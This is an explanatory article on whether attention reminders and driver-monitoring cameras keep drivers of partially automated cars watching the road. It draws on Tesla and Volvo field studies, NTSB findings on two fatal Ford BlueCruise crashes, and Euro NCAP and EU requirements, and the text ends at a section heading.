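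Whether drivers still need to watch the road depends on how much of the steering the system does. If it guides the wheel continuously, the car may stay in its lane with very little effort from the driver, who can become as complacent as someone supervising fully automated steering. An alternative is to leave the steering to the driver and push the wheel only when the car strays outside certain limits. Cabrall and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Petermeijer and colleagues in which this limited support avoided the complacency that followed continuous support.

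That result fits the 1996 experiment, since in both cases people kept or regained a part of the job that required looking. But it concerns complacency after steering support, which doesn't directly measure gaze. A driver could also learn to look down and rely on the wheel pushing back at the edge of the lane as an alarm.

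## Do attention reminders bring the eyes back, and does the effect last?

An attention reminder signals the driver to resume watching, or to show that they are watching, while the automation stays in control. The car infers attention from behavior it can measure, such as force or touch on the steering wheel, or the direction of the driver's head or eyes. If that behavior is missing for long enough, a signal comes on and usually gets stronger until the driver responds.

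### How a reminder escalates

Designers tend to make the first signal mild because a strong one is annoying and could startle a driver into swerving or braking hard. But a mild signal is often only visual, so a driver who is looking elsewhere may not see it.

In *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) measured how much faster drivers respond when a visual alert is combined with seat vibration. On a test track, 25 people did tasks such as sending an email from a tablet while a partially automated car drove, and took control when an alert came on. They took an average of 4.8 seconds when the alert was only visual and 1.3 seconds when the seat also vibrated. Some people missed a yellow warning light altogether, and adding sound or vibration after a few seconds is meant to reach them.

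*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the full sequence of attention reminders in Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, in the 2020 Model 3. When a sensor detected too little turning force on the steering wheel, the reminders began on the touchscreen beside the wheel.

| Stage | Signals and consequences | Average length when the reminder escalated |
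|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small gray icon of hands on a wheel, a message to apply slight turning force, flashing blue light | 13.2 seconds |
| 2 | Icon turns red, light flashes faster, one short tone | 3.0 seconds |
| 3 | Two short tones | 8.9 seconds, together with stage 4 |
| 4 | Large red icon, continuous tone, car slows down, no more automated steering on that drive | |

At 60 mph, a car travels more than a quarter of a mile during the first two stages. The timing varied with the driver's behavior and the road, and three sequences went directly from the first stage to the last.

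Drivers could stop the sequence by turning the steering wheel slightly, rolling a scroll wheel on it or pressing a stalk. They nudged the steering wheel in 66% of cases, sometimes with a knee, and used the scroll wheels in 14%. Each of these actions stops the flashing light, so the reminder reinforces them even when the driver doesn't look at the road.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, funded the analysis. Its president, David Harkey, says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people will do exactly what they learn to do, even if they learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds."

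### Prompts on a test track

In a second experiment, Blanco and colleagues tested reminders triggered by inattention rather than steering force. Fifty-six people rode in a partially automated car for three one-hour sessions, doing tablet tasks whenever an experimenter asked. A prototype monitoring system prompted 18 people after two seconds of inattention and 21 after seven seconds. The other 17 received no prompts. Each prompt started with a light, then added seat vibration after five seconds and sound after ten.

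The researchers compared how much drivers watched the road in the 15 seconds before and after a prompt. Dividing the time spent looking away by the number of looks away gives a rough average length for each one.

| | Prompt after 2 seconds | Prompt after 7 seconds | No prompts (random moment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time watching the road before the prompt | 34.5% | 17.2% | 18.2% |
| Time watching the road after the prompt | 31.5% | 27.9% | – |
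| Rough length of a look away, before | 3.0 seconds | 5.0 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Rough length of a look away, after | 3.0 seconds | 3.5 seconds | – |

Drivers watched the road for 1.6 seconds more in the 15 seconds after a seven-second prompt than they had before it. Some of this increase was inevitable, because these prompts came on only after a long look away, which had left little time for watching the road. But drivers also watched the road more after a seven-second prompt than unprompted drivers did at random moments, so the prompts probably had a real effect.

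The two-second prompts caused no further increase, but the drivers who received them already watched the road about twice as much as the others. The prompts seem to have interrupted these drivers before they could look away for long. Even so, the drivers spent about two-thirds of the time looking elsewhere, partly because the experimenter kept giving them tasks.

Drivers' response to the prompts weakened within three hours, with the average reaction time rising from 2.4 seconds in the first session to 3.0 seconds in the other two. About a quarter of the prompts the researchers sampled continued into the vibration stage. Some drivers apparently learned that they could ignore the light.

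### Did the prompted drivers catch more failures?

Vasquez (2015), in *The Effects of a Driver Monitoring System on Drivers' Trust*, analyzed how the same 56 drivers responded when the car drifted out of its lane without any alert. The experimenter caused the drift during one session and also disabled the prompts, so only a driver who was already checking the road, or who happened to look up, could see the problem in time.

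| | Prompt after 2 seconds | Prompt after 7 seconds | No prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up during the silent drift | 44% | 80% | 41% |
| Took control without being told to | 44% | 70% | 35% |
| Left the lane | 88% | 85% | 100% |

Drivers in the seven-second group were significantly more likely to look up than drivers without prompts (80% versus 41%). Vasquez describes them as more than five times as likely, but that figure compares odds, and the share who looked up was only about twice as high. The differences in taking control and leaving the lane were not statistically significant, and most drivers in every group left the lane. Blanco and colleagues likewise found no overall effect of the prompts on how quickly people reacted to lane drifts.

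Although the two-second group watched the road most, it did little better than the group without prompts. Vasquez suggests that these drivers either relied on the prompts to tell them when to look or had grown used to ignoring them. The two-second group had received an average of 76 prompts before the silent drift, compared with 20 in the seven-second group. The difference between the two prompted groups was not significant, so it could also be due to chance.

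An alert about the drift itself worked far better than any of these measures. When the seat vibrated and a light came on as the car began to drift, drivers took control in 53 of 54 cases, compared with 26 of 49 without an alert. But such an alert works only for failures the car can detect.

More recent work suggests that reminders may have the least effect on the drivers who need them most. NC State's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (2025) reports that prompts were good at getting drivers to engage with their surroundings and take over when necessary, but had little or no effect on deeply distracted drivers. One of the prompts, shown on a driving simulator's display, was a conversational text message about driving. A driver absorbed in something else may not read such a message, or may read it without much thought.

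### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues, from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. After about an hour and a half of training, each used a Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month, while cameras recorded their face, hands and surroundings. The study covered everyday use, which a few hours on a test track can't show.

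The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. Of these reminders, 98% ended at the first, silent stage. The other 72 escalated, 16 of them to a lockout, in which the driver lost access to Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
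| Escalated reminders, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Drivers with a hand on the wheel when a reminder began | 80% | 43% |

The rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. In the period from ten seconds before a first-stage reminder to ten seconds after it, drivers also spent more time on activities unrelated to driving. Their time looking down or over the shoulder rose by nine percentage points, while their time looking at the touchscreen fell by eight. Drivers seem mostly to have replaced looks at the screen with looks at other things inside the car, so the share of time they spent looking at the road apparently changed very little.

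The first-stage reminder did not bring drivers' eyes back to the road. Drivers spent 77% of the time looking at the road and mirrors before the reminder, 56% while it was on, and 74% afterward. While it was on, looks at the touchscreen rose from 12% to 32%. Drivers looked at the touchscreen and turned the wheel, probably because the reminder was a message on the touchscreen to turn the wheel.

### Why fewer escalations can mean better timing

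A driver can avoid escalations without paying more attention, by learning how long the first stage lasts, so a carmaker that counted only escalations could overestimate how much more attentive these drivers had become. A driver who is reading messages when the blue light starts to flash usually has more than ten seconds before a tone sounds, enough time to finish a sentence, nudge the wheel and go back to reading. The car would record this as one mild reminder and a prompt response.

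The hand movements fit this explanation. In week 4, drivers with their hands off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back, as long as in week 1. But they took their hands off again about 1.1 seconds sooner after the reminder ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the sequence and found "windows of opportunity" for other activities.

This may still have been an improvement. By week 4, drivers had about 69 more mild reminders per 1,000 miles but about three fewer escalated ones. The escalated ones lasted about 16 seconds on average, and crash risk grows the longer a driver's attention is away, so several short lapses could be safer than one long one. But IIHS points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them have little value. The study did not measure whether drivers missed hazards, so we don't know which effect was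 larger.

The size of these changes is uncertain for several reasons. The number of reminders varied enormously between the 14 drivers, so a few of them may account for much of the trend. Because of poor light and sunglasses, the researchers could not code glances for about a third of the first-stage reminders and 42 of the 72 escalated ones. Tesla also updated the software repeatedly during the study. Finally, every car had reminders, so the researchers could not compare these drivers with drivers who had none. Drivers may have looked away more simply because they had come to trust the steering.

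### The Volvo drivers

A companion study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), followed 29 drivers who each used a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system also monitored force on the steering wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The first update made the automated steering available more continuously. The second strengthened the reminder by adding a picture of hands on a wheel that changed from amber to red, along with repeating tones that escalated to pulsing ones.

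The researchers recorded how long drivers spent on distractions that used their eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, using the car's screen, eating or grooming.

| | Before both updates (10 drivers) | After the steering update (10 drivers) | After the reminder update too (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
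| Distracted while driving manually, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Total hours with Pilot Assist | 2.6 | 3.0 | 25.9 |

Reagan and colleagues could not separate the effect of the stronger reminder from the effects of the steering update, recruitment and training. Distraction hardly increased over the month in the group that had the stronger reminder, but this group was also the most distracted from the start. Neither finding shows whether the reminder worked, because the group differed from the others in too many ways. For this group, the researchers recruited people who drove a lot on highways, and their training emphasized the benefits of the automation instead of its limits. These drivers also used Pilot Assist far more.

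In the second half of the month, drivers in the last group kept both hands off the wheel for an average of 3.8 seconds at a time when using Pilot Assist, compared with 11.1 seconds in the first group. This was the one hopeful sign, and Volvo's representatives considered the shorter periods consistent with the purpose of the updates. But the same confounding factors apply, and a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where a driver is looking.

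Drivers can satisfy a hands-on-wheel rule while doing something else. In the last two weeks, drivers in the middle group had at least one hand on the wheel almost all the time with Pilot Assist on, yet they spent 24% of that time on activities such as eating and grooming. The 24% figure comes from only about 36 minutes of driving, so it is a poor guide to how common the behavior is.

### False alarms and annoyance

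Vasquez reports that about 44% of the prompts on the test track were false, meaning they came on when the driver was already watching the road or escalated after the driver had looked up. Drivers in the two-second group received 223 prompts an hour, and those in the seven-second group received 64. One driver in the two-second group complained of looking up and finding that "nothing was happening."

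The two-second group rated their satisfaction with the number of alerts 4.7 out of 7, and the seven-second group rated theirs 5.7. Prompted drivers also trusted the automation less than drivers without prompts, though trust was fairly high in every group. Lower trust is not necessarily bad, since too much trust contributes to poor monitoring. The greater danger is that drivers will stop responding to the prompts.

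How often drivers are prompted may matter more here than the share of prompts that are false. Before the silent drift, 36 of the two-second group's 76 prompts (47%) were false, compared with 8 of the seven-second group's 20 (40%). Although these shares are fairly similar, only the seven-second group, which received fewer prompts, looked up more often than unprompted drivers. A designer who shortens the allowed time to prevent long looks away therefore risks producing so many prompts that drivers ignore them.

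About half of Autopilot's reminders to hold the wheel came on when the driver already had at least one hand on it but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. In the first week, this was true of 80% of reminders. Drivers may have let go of the wheel more as the month went on partly because holding it had not prevented the reminders.

### Lockout as a deterrent

A lockout gives drivers a stronger reason to respond, because they lose the use of the system if they ignore the reminder. Regular users of partial automation describe reminders as only mildly annoying but lockouts as far more unpleasant, according to earlier research that Mueller and colleagues cite.

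In *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving*, Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) tested a prototype with 25 drivers and found that drivers complied with its prompts and alerts substantially more when there were consequences for not responding. This is good evidence that consequences make drivers respond, but whether they also make drivers watch the road depends on what response the system requires.

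In the Autopilot study, the number of lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and then one. Mueller and colleagues regard lockouts as an effective deterrent, especially for people who repeatedly stop paying attention for long periods. That is plausible, but one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts and three others had the rest, so the decline mostly reflects one person's behavior. The counts also don't show whether that driver watched the road more or just became better at responding before the last stage.

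Some of these drivers may not have understood why they were locked out, which would make the lockout a weaker deterrent. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, in two cases within two seconds. In eight of the nine lockouts for which the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the sequence began, so those drivers may have thought they were doing what the system required.

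A lockout also returns steering to a driver who may not be ready. Autopilot slowed the car first, which gives the driver more time but creates other risks in moving traffic.

### Would a camera make a difference?

The Model 3 had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it to monitor attention at the time of the study. If a system tracks gaze, drivers have to look up to cancel a reminder and can't just press a knee against the wheel, which is much closer to the reminder's purpose. Drivers who have a hand on the wheel but are looking away from the road would also get a reminder, provided that the camera classifies their gaze correctly.

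Drivers could probably learn the timing of these reminders too. Suppose a reminder comes on after five seconds of looking away, and a one-second look at the road resets the timer. A driver who learned this could look away for five out of every six seconds, or 83% of the time, without triggering a reminder. Drivers became slower to react to the test-track prompts within a few hours, even though those prompts responded to inattention rather than steering force.

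Mueller and colleagues suggest starting reminders sooner, escalating them faster, and accounting for how many reminders a driver has recently received and how far those escalated. They acknowledge that these ideas need testing. A system could also limit the total time a driver looks away in each minute, which would make it harder to avoid reminders by glancing up briefly to reset the timer. However, on a test track, some drivers still crashed even though reminders had kept their eyes forward.

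## How does a camera decide that a driver is watching?

A driver monitoring camera takes pictures of the driver's face, and software uses them to estimate which way the head and eyes are pointing. To judge whether the driver is watching the road, the software matches that direction to a zone, such as the windshield or the center screen. A timer measures how long the driver looks away from the road, and an alert comes on when that time reaches a limit. A reset rule determines how long the driver has to look back before the timer returns to zero.

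*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one such system in detail. The NTSB investigated two crashes from early 2024 in which the drivers of 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es were using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, in a mode that lets people take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. In that mode, only the camera checks whether the driver is watching. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph without braking or steering, and in both cases the system had classed the driver as attentive for the last five seconds before impact.

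### From a picture to a gaze zone

The camera has to see the driver's face at night, so these systems usually light it with infrared, which people can't see. *Improving Methods to Measure Attentiveness through Driver Monitoring* (Miller, Herbers and colleagues, 2022) used data from two sets of cars with infrared lamps and an infrared camera on the steering column. At least ten times a second, the software estimated where the driver was looking.

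The camera can use the direction of the driver's face and eyes. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which sets out how Europe's main car safety rating program scores driver-monitoring systems, names two ways of looking away. In an "owl" movement, the driver mainly turns the head. In a "lizard" movement, the face stays forward and mainly the eyes move. A system that tracks only the head can detect owl movements but will miss lizard movements.

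In the first of the two Ford crashes, in San Antonio, Texas, the camera stored one picture of the driver, taken two seconds before impact. He was sitting upright and facing forward, with his head turned slightly to the right. One eye looked closed and the other partly open. According to the list of glances in the NTSB report, he was looking at the center screen at that moment, so a system that tracked only his head could easily have classified him as watching the road.

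Once the software has a gaze direction, it assigns that direction to a zone. The Mach-E's zones include the windshield, the instrument cluster behind the wheel, the upper and lower center console, the side windows and the footwells. Only a gaze toward the windshield counts as attentive.

Mistakes are most likely near the borders between zones. NTSB gives the Mach-E camera's maximum error as 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the bottom of the windshield, which is 36 inches from the driver's eyes. The camera could therefore count a driver looking just below that border as watching the road, or one looking just above it as distracted.

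Systems that treat a glance at a mirror differently from a glance at a phone need even more precision. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) points out that the areas a driver needs to check are often right next to areas unrelated to driving. If a system can't tell them apart, it has to apply the stricter time limit to both, and drivers get more alerts when they check something useful. Seeing Machines sells driver monitoring technology, so it has an interest in promoting accurate tracking, but the size of the Mach-E's error supports the point.

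### Timers and resets

The Mach-E's timer lets the driver look away from the road for five continuous seconds. If the driver is looking at the instrument cluster when the time runs out, a visual alert appears there, and a chime follows three seconds later if the driver still hasn't looked up. If the driver is looking anywhere else off the road, the visual alert and the chime come together. After that, the system adds a continuous sound and a signal the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes to about 6 mph or a complete stop.

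In most situations, the timer returns to zero as soon as the system detects a 0.2-second look at the road. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 of every five seconds, or 96% of the time, without an alert.

A reset this short also makes the system more sensitive to tracking errors. Suppose the software classifies gaze five times a second and, while the driver is looking at the console, wrongly classifies 2% of readings as looks at the road. A five-second look at the console produces 25 readings, and the chance that all are correct is 0.98^25, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, at least one wrong reading would restart the timer even though the driver never looked up.

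Real errors tend to cluster because a reflection on a driver's glasses can last several seconds, so the true effect could be smaller or larger. But a rule that required two seconds of looking at the road would be much harder to reset by mistake, because that would take ten wrong readings in a row.

### Rules that add up glances

A timer for single glances starts afresh each time the driver looks up, so it can't distinguish a driver who looks at a map once from one who keeps going back to it. Researchers have developed several rules that take earlier glances into account:

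- The SAVE-IT project's algorithm combines the length of the current look away with the share of the last three seconds that the driver spent looking off the road, according to Miller and colleagues.
- Victor and colleagues measured the share of the last minute that the driver spent looking at the center of the road.
- Donmez, Boyle and Lee combined the length of the current glance with the accumulated length of earlier ones.
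- Euro NCAP looks for a total of ten seconds away from the road within any 30 seconds, though it also accepts other methods.

AttenD, an algorithm by Kircher and Ahlström, uses a buffer that drains while the driver looks away from the road and refills while the driver looks at it. The driver counts as distracted when the buffer is empty. NHTSA describes the buffer's level as the amount of information about the road that the driver possesses. This is a sensible way to think about short glances, because a driver who looks up for half a second between two looks at a screen learns little about the road and can safely look away for less time than one who has watched it for a while.

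AttenD also distinguishes glances needed for driving, such as those at the speedometer or a mirror, from unrelated ones, so it can treat a mirror check more leniently than a glance at a text message. A later version uses several buffers and adjusts them to the situation, so that it requires more glances to the side near an on-ramp.

Such adjustments are useful because careful drivers often look away from the road ahead. Miller and colleagues found that their first algorithm sometimes classed drivers as inattentive when they were turning at an intersection or checking the next lane. They also found that speed was important for interpreting a driver's glances.

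Miller and colleagues needed correct answers to test the algorithms against, so they rated drivers in ten-second clips on a four-level scale from "not distracted" to "very distracted". In an early set of 100 clips, two raters working independently agreed 91% of the time. Drivers rated as more distracted had also spent more time looking off the road, which the researchers take as support for the ratings.

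That support is weak, because long or unnecessary looks off the road were already part of the levels' definitions. The ratings also don't show whether the drivers would have missed a hazard. An algorithm that agrees with the ratings can identify drivers who look distracted to a careful observer, which is useful, but it doesn't necessarily identify those who would fail to brake.

### Five seconds in San Antonio

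On February 24, 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a man was driving a Mach-E on Interstate 10 and following directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane. The road was straight and lit, and he had a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at his speed. Another driver had already swerved around it. The Mach-E hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver.

The car's automatic emergency braking did not activate. Ford told investigators that it would not expect such systems to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle under these conditions, so the driver was the only remaining safeguard. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, but he told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

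The monitoring system had stored where the driver looked in the last five seconds. The table shows how Ford's timer and AttenD's buffer would each treat those glances. AttenD's result depends on how much the buffer holds and how fast it refills, so the example assumes that it holds two seconds, starts full, and drains and refills at the same speed.

| Time before impact | Looking at | Length | Ford's five-second timer | Two-second buffer |
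|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0–3.6 s | Console | 1.4 s | Reaches 1.4 s | Falls to 0.6 s |
| 3.6–3.2 s | Road | 0.4 s | Resets | Rises to 1.0 s |
| 3.2–1.6 s | Console | 1.6 s | Reaches 1.6 s | Empty 2.2 s before impact |
| 1.6–1.2 s | Road | 0.4 s | Resets | Rises to 0.4 s |
| 1.2–0.2 s | Console | 1.0 s | Reaches 1.0 s | Empty 0.8 s before impact |
| 0.2–0 s | Road | 0.2 s | Resets | Rises to 0.2 s |

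The driver looked at the console for four of the five seconds, but the timer never reached a third of its limit. Each look at the console was also shorter than the two-second maximum that the FOCAL program teaches, so each was acceptable on its own. But he looked at the road only briefly in between, and drivers seldom catch an unexpected hazard in glances that short.

Shortening the limit to 3.5 seconds would not have changed the result for these glances, since the longest lasted 1.6 seconds. If the system had added up the glances away from the road and reset the total only after the driver watched the road for two full seconds, a 3.5-second limit would have triggered an alert 0.7 seconds before impact. The buffer would have alerted the driver 2.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 240 feet from the Honda.

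The NTSB concludes that because brief glances could reset the timer, the system "does not effectively mitigate visual distraction". The glances support this conclusion, but they don't show that a better rule would have prevented the crash. An alert at 240 feet would have left the driver very little time to look up, recognize that the Honda wasn't moving, and brake or steer.

### What the record can't settle

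The monitoring system stored only the last five seconds. Records sent to Ford by a separate data program show that the driver received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each came after he had looked away for either five or eight seconds, depending on whether the alert began as a visual one on the instrument cluster. The program didn't record which zone he was looking at. The module that should have saved pictures of the road ahead recorded nothing about the crash.

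The NTSB adds the two long looks to the final four seconds and concludes that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. But the first alert came on 29 seconds before impact, so all but one second of the look that triggered it happened before that period began. Within the last 30 seconds, the record shows 10 to 13 seconds of looking away, plus however long the driver took to look up after each alert. He may have looked away for 14 seconds or more, but the record doesn't prove it.

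Both long looks fell within the 30 seconds before the second alert from Ford's timer, and together they lasted at least ten seconds. Without a reset, the rule of ten seconds in 30 would therefore also have produced an alert by then.

NTSB describes the count as resetting after the driver looks at the road for two seconds, so the outcome depends on glances that nobody recorded. If the driver looked at the road for two seconds between the long looks, and again after the second alert, the count would have restarted from zero each time and been far below ten seconds at impact. If he didn't look up for that long after the second alert, the count would have continued from five or eight seconds and could have reached ten before the crash.

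How long a driver must look at the road to reset the timer can also vary between cars. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has testers follow the strategy the manufacturer describes and keep their looks at the road shorter than that system's reset time. Two cars with the same ten-second limit may therefore respond differently to the same driver.

The shorter rules are also in some doubt. The recording began while the driver was already looking at the console, so his first look may have lasted longer than the 1.4 seconds recorded. If that look began at least 2.1 seconds before the recording, a 3.5-second timer would have gone off. That would mean he looked up only very briefly after the second alert, which is possible given what he did next. His buffer may also have been less than full at the start, so it would have emptied sooner.

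Even the total time he spent looking at the road is slightly unclear. The glances listed in the NTSB report add up to one second, but another passage gives a maximum of 0.4 seconds, which is probably the length of the longest single glance.

It is even less clear whether one more alert would have changed anything. When the second alert came on, the Honda was about 880 feet ahead, within the driver's line of sight. He must have looked at the road within the next three seconds, or the alert would have continued, but he then went back to the screen. A buffer could have warned him roughly three seconds earlier during each of the long looks, which might have helped. But he had already responded to two alerts in half a minute without starting to watch the road properly.

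### A phone in front of the windshield

The second crash happened in Philadelphia on March 3, 2024, at 3:16 a.m. A Mach-E traveling at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit hit a stopped car, which struck another stopped car in front of it. The drivers of both stopped cars died.

The monitoring system recorded the Ford driver as looking at the windshield for all of the last five seconds and classed her as attentive with high confidence. Its one stored picture shows her facing forward with both eyes open. It also shows her hand around a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

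NTSB investigators tested whether a phone in that position could mislead the system. In a parked Mach-E, they had a man of similar height look at different points while they watched a live display of how the system classified his gaze.

| Where he looked | Zone the system chose |
|---|---|
| Lower part of the windshield | Windshield |
| Just below the windshield | Instruments |
| Top of the steering wheel, with no phone | Instruments |
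| Phone held upright at the top of the wheel | Windshield |
| Phone held sideways at the top of the wheel | Windshield |

The software handled the border of the windshield well except once, when the man moved his head a lot because he was holding the phone sideways, and the result alternated between two zones. But it classed both looks at the phone as looks at the road. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it can't see what is between the top of the wheel and the windshield. The driver's eyes are in much the same position whether he is looking at a phone in his line of sight or a car 500 feet away.

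This test involved one person in a stationary car. It shows that the system could make this mistake, but not how often drivers benefit from it.

Neither a buffer nor a rule that adds up glances would have helped in those five seconds, because both depend on the gaze zones they receive and would have counted the whole time as watching the road. Investigators could, however, see a hand holding something in the stored picture, so software that recognizes hands and phones might have detected the problem without relying on gaze. Euro NCAP tests several phone positions, but for a phone held up in view of the windshield, it excludes the central area, where gaze is probably least useful for distinguishing a phone from the road.

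It is hard to say how much the camera's mistake contributed to the crash. NTSB estimates the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, and a blood test found cannabis. A drunk driver might have failed to react even while looking at the stopped cars. The Mach-E's camera system was not designed to detect impairment.

At 71 mph, she also had less time to notice the stopped cars, which would have been in view for about five seconds at most, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. A car ahead of her swerved around them shortly before the crash and may have blocked her view for part of that time. Investigators could not examine her phone, and her phone records contain no call or text at the moment of the crash, so even her distraction is an inference, though a reasonable one.

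CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* reports Ford's response that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor. In San Antonio, however, the impaired driver was the man in the stopped Honda, and police found no signs that the Ford driver was intoxicated. No equipment failure explains the missing alerts. The San Antonio timer reset as Ford had designed it to, so the weakness was in the design, which NTSB has asked Ford to change.

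### Glasses, darkness and different faces

The San Antonio evidence depends on how accurate the camera was. The driver was wearing glasses at night, and his eyes were at least partly closed in the only stored picture. The software produced the list of glances, and there was no video to check it against. His account of following directions on the screen makes the list believable, but a few of the 0.2-second readings could be wrong.

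Glasses can reflect the infrared light, and thick frames can hide the eyes. The effect of sunglasses depends on how much infrared passes through the lenses. A pair that looks very dark to a person may be almost clear to the camera, and the reverse can also happen. Narrow eye openings leave less of the eye for the software to track, so a system developed mainly with wide-eyed faces could work worse for people with narrower eyes.

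Euro NCAP requires manufacturers to show that their systems cope with a range of people and conditions before it awards points.

| Condition | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Light from 1 lux (night) to 100,000 lux (bright day) | Work |
| Skin from the lightest to the darkest type on the Fitzpatrick scale | Work |
| Eye openings from 6 to 12 mm | Work |
| Drivers from their late teens to age 80 | Work |
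| Lenses that let through more than 70% of the camera's light, including those with thick rims | Work |
| Face masks, short beards and long beards | Work |
| Sunglasses that let through less than 15% of the camera's light | Work, or tell the driver it isn't working |
| Hats, hair over the eyes or thick eyelash makeup | Work, or tell the driver it isn't working |
| A hand at the top of the steering wheel | Work, or tell the driver it isn't working |

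A system that stops working has to notify the driver within ten seconds. This safeguard is important in a hands-free car, where a driver might otherwise assume that no warning means the system is working. But it applies only to complete failures. If the software finds the eyes but misjudges their direction by a few degrees, it may not detect the error.

We can't infer how accurate any particular car is from these requirements. Much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer, which submits a file at least two months before testing. Independent laboratories then check a sample. For distractions unrelated to driving, they test at least half of the places where the manufacturer says the system can detect the driver looking away. In each test, the driver wears one randomly chosen accessory from Euro NCAP's list of items that may obstruct the camera's view.

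Testing with randomly chosen accessories is a good idea because a manufacturer can't prepare for one particular pair of glasses. But spot checks are better at finding complete failures than occasional ones. A system that missed 5% of looks away would still have about a 60% chance of passing ten independent tests. To find out whether a system missed looks away more often in people with darker skin or narrower eyes, testers would need many drivers from each group and many looks from each driver.

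Lighting is also easier on the test track than on the road. Laboratories must avoid strong shadows across the test area and, in direct sunlight, may not drive directly toward or away from the sun. These rules make tests easier to repeat. But sunlight contains a lot of infrared, so a low sun on one side of the face is a likely cause of tracking errors, and a system that passes every track test could still have trouble on an evening commute.

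A test driver also evaluates each car on public roads and notes alerts that come on for no good reason. Euro NCAP can withhold points for a feature that drivers would find seriously unacceptable. This discourages manufacturers from catching more distraction simply by making the system oversensitive, which could lead drivers to ignore its alerts.

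## What do laws and safety ratings require?

New cars, vans, trucks and buses in the European Union must have a system that warns drivers who look away from the road for too long. The requirement took effect for new vehicle types on July 7, 2024, and for all new vehicles on July 7, 2026. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) confirms this for cars and vans.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) sets the basic duty. It defines the system as one that helps drivers keep paying attention to traffic and warns them when they are distracted. That definition could include daydreaming, but the technical rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) cover only long visual distraction, because the European Commission wanted requirements that carmakers could meet with technology that was still fairly new.

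### The European time limits

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) limit how long a driver can look down before the car must warn them. The limit is 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more and 6 seconds between 20 and 49 km/h. Carmakers can add up to 1.5 seconds to either limit in conditions they have told the authorities may affect the system. The visual warning must come with a sound or vibration, so drivers looking at their laps should still notice it.

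Oddly, the two limits let a driver travel much farther without looking up at 49 km/h than at 50 km/h. The car covers 82 meters in 6 seconds at the lower speed, but only 49 meters in 3.5 seconds at the higher speed. The slower driver is also probably on a street with cyclists and pedestrians.

While the rule was still a draft, the European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, called it "incomprehensible" to give drivers a longer limit in towns than on faster roads (ETSC, 2023). The rule never counts looks through the windows as distraction, so the longer limit is not needed to spare drivers in towns from warnings when they check side streets.

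### Which looks count

The warning depends on whether the driver is looking at Area 3, which is defined in the annexes. Area 3 is roughly everything in the car more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, except the windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to the left or right. For a screen 70 cm in front of the driver's eyes, the boundary is about 40 cm below eye level. Carmakers may cover a larger area.

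ETSC complained that the draft effectively covered only the driver's lap and feet and the equivalent space on the passenger's side. After the Commission adopted the rule, ETSC's automation expert repeated the criticism in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) and predicted that systems meeting only the minimum would be "virtually useless."

That criticism goes a little too far, because the official test includes the instrument cluster, center screen and climate controls if they are inside Area 3, so a low screen would count. But the criticism is right about a screen or phone mounted high on the dashboard. A phone held at the top of the steering wheel, as in the Philadelphia crash, would probably fall within the margin around the windshield, in which case the law would require no warning even if the camera recognized the phone.

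The timer also measures how long the driver looks at Area 3, not how long the driver looks away from the road. Someone who looks from a phone in their lap to a high screen and back has left Area 3, which can restart the timer. The system must ignore very brief departures, but carmakers choose the cutoff, which can be as short as 0.05 seconds. Nothing requires the system to add up repeated short looks, so the San Antonio driver's glances in his last five seconds would not have triggered a warning.

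### Does the car need a camera, and can the driver turn it off?

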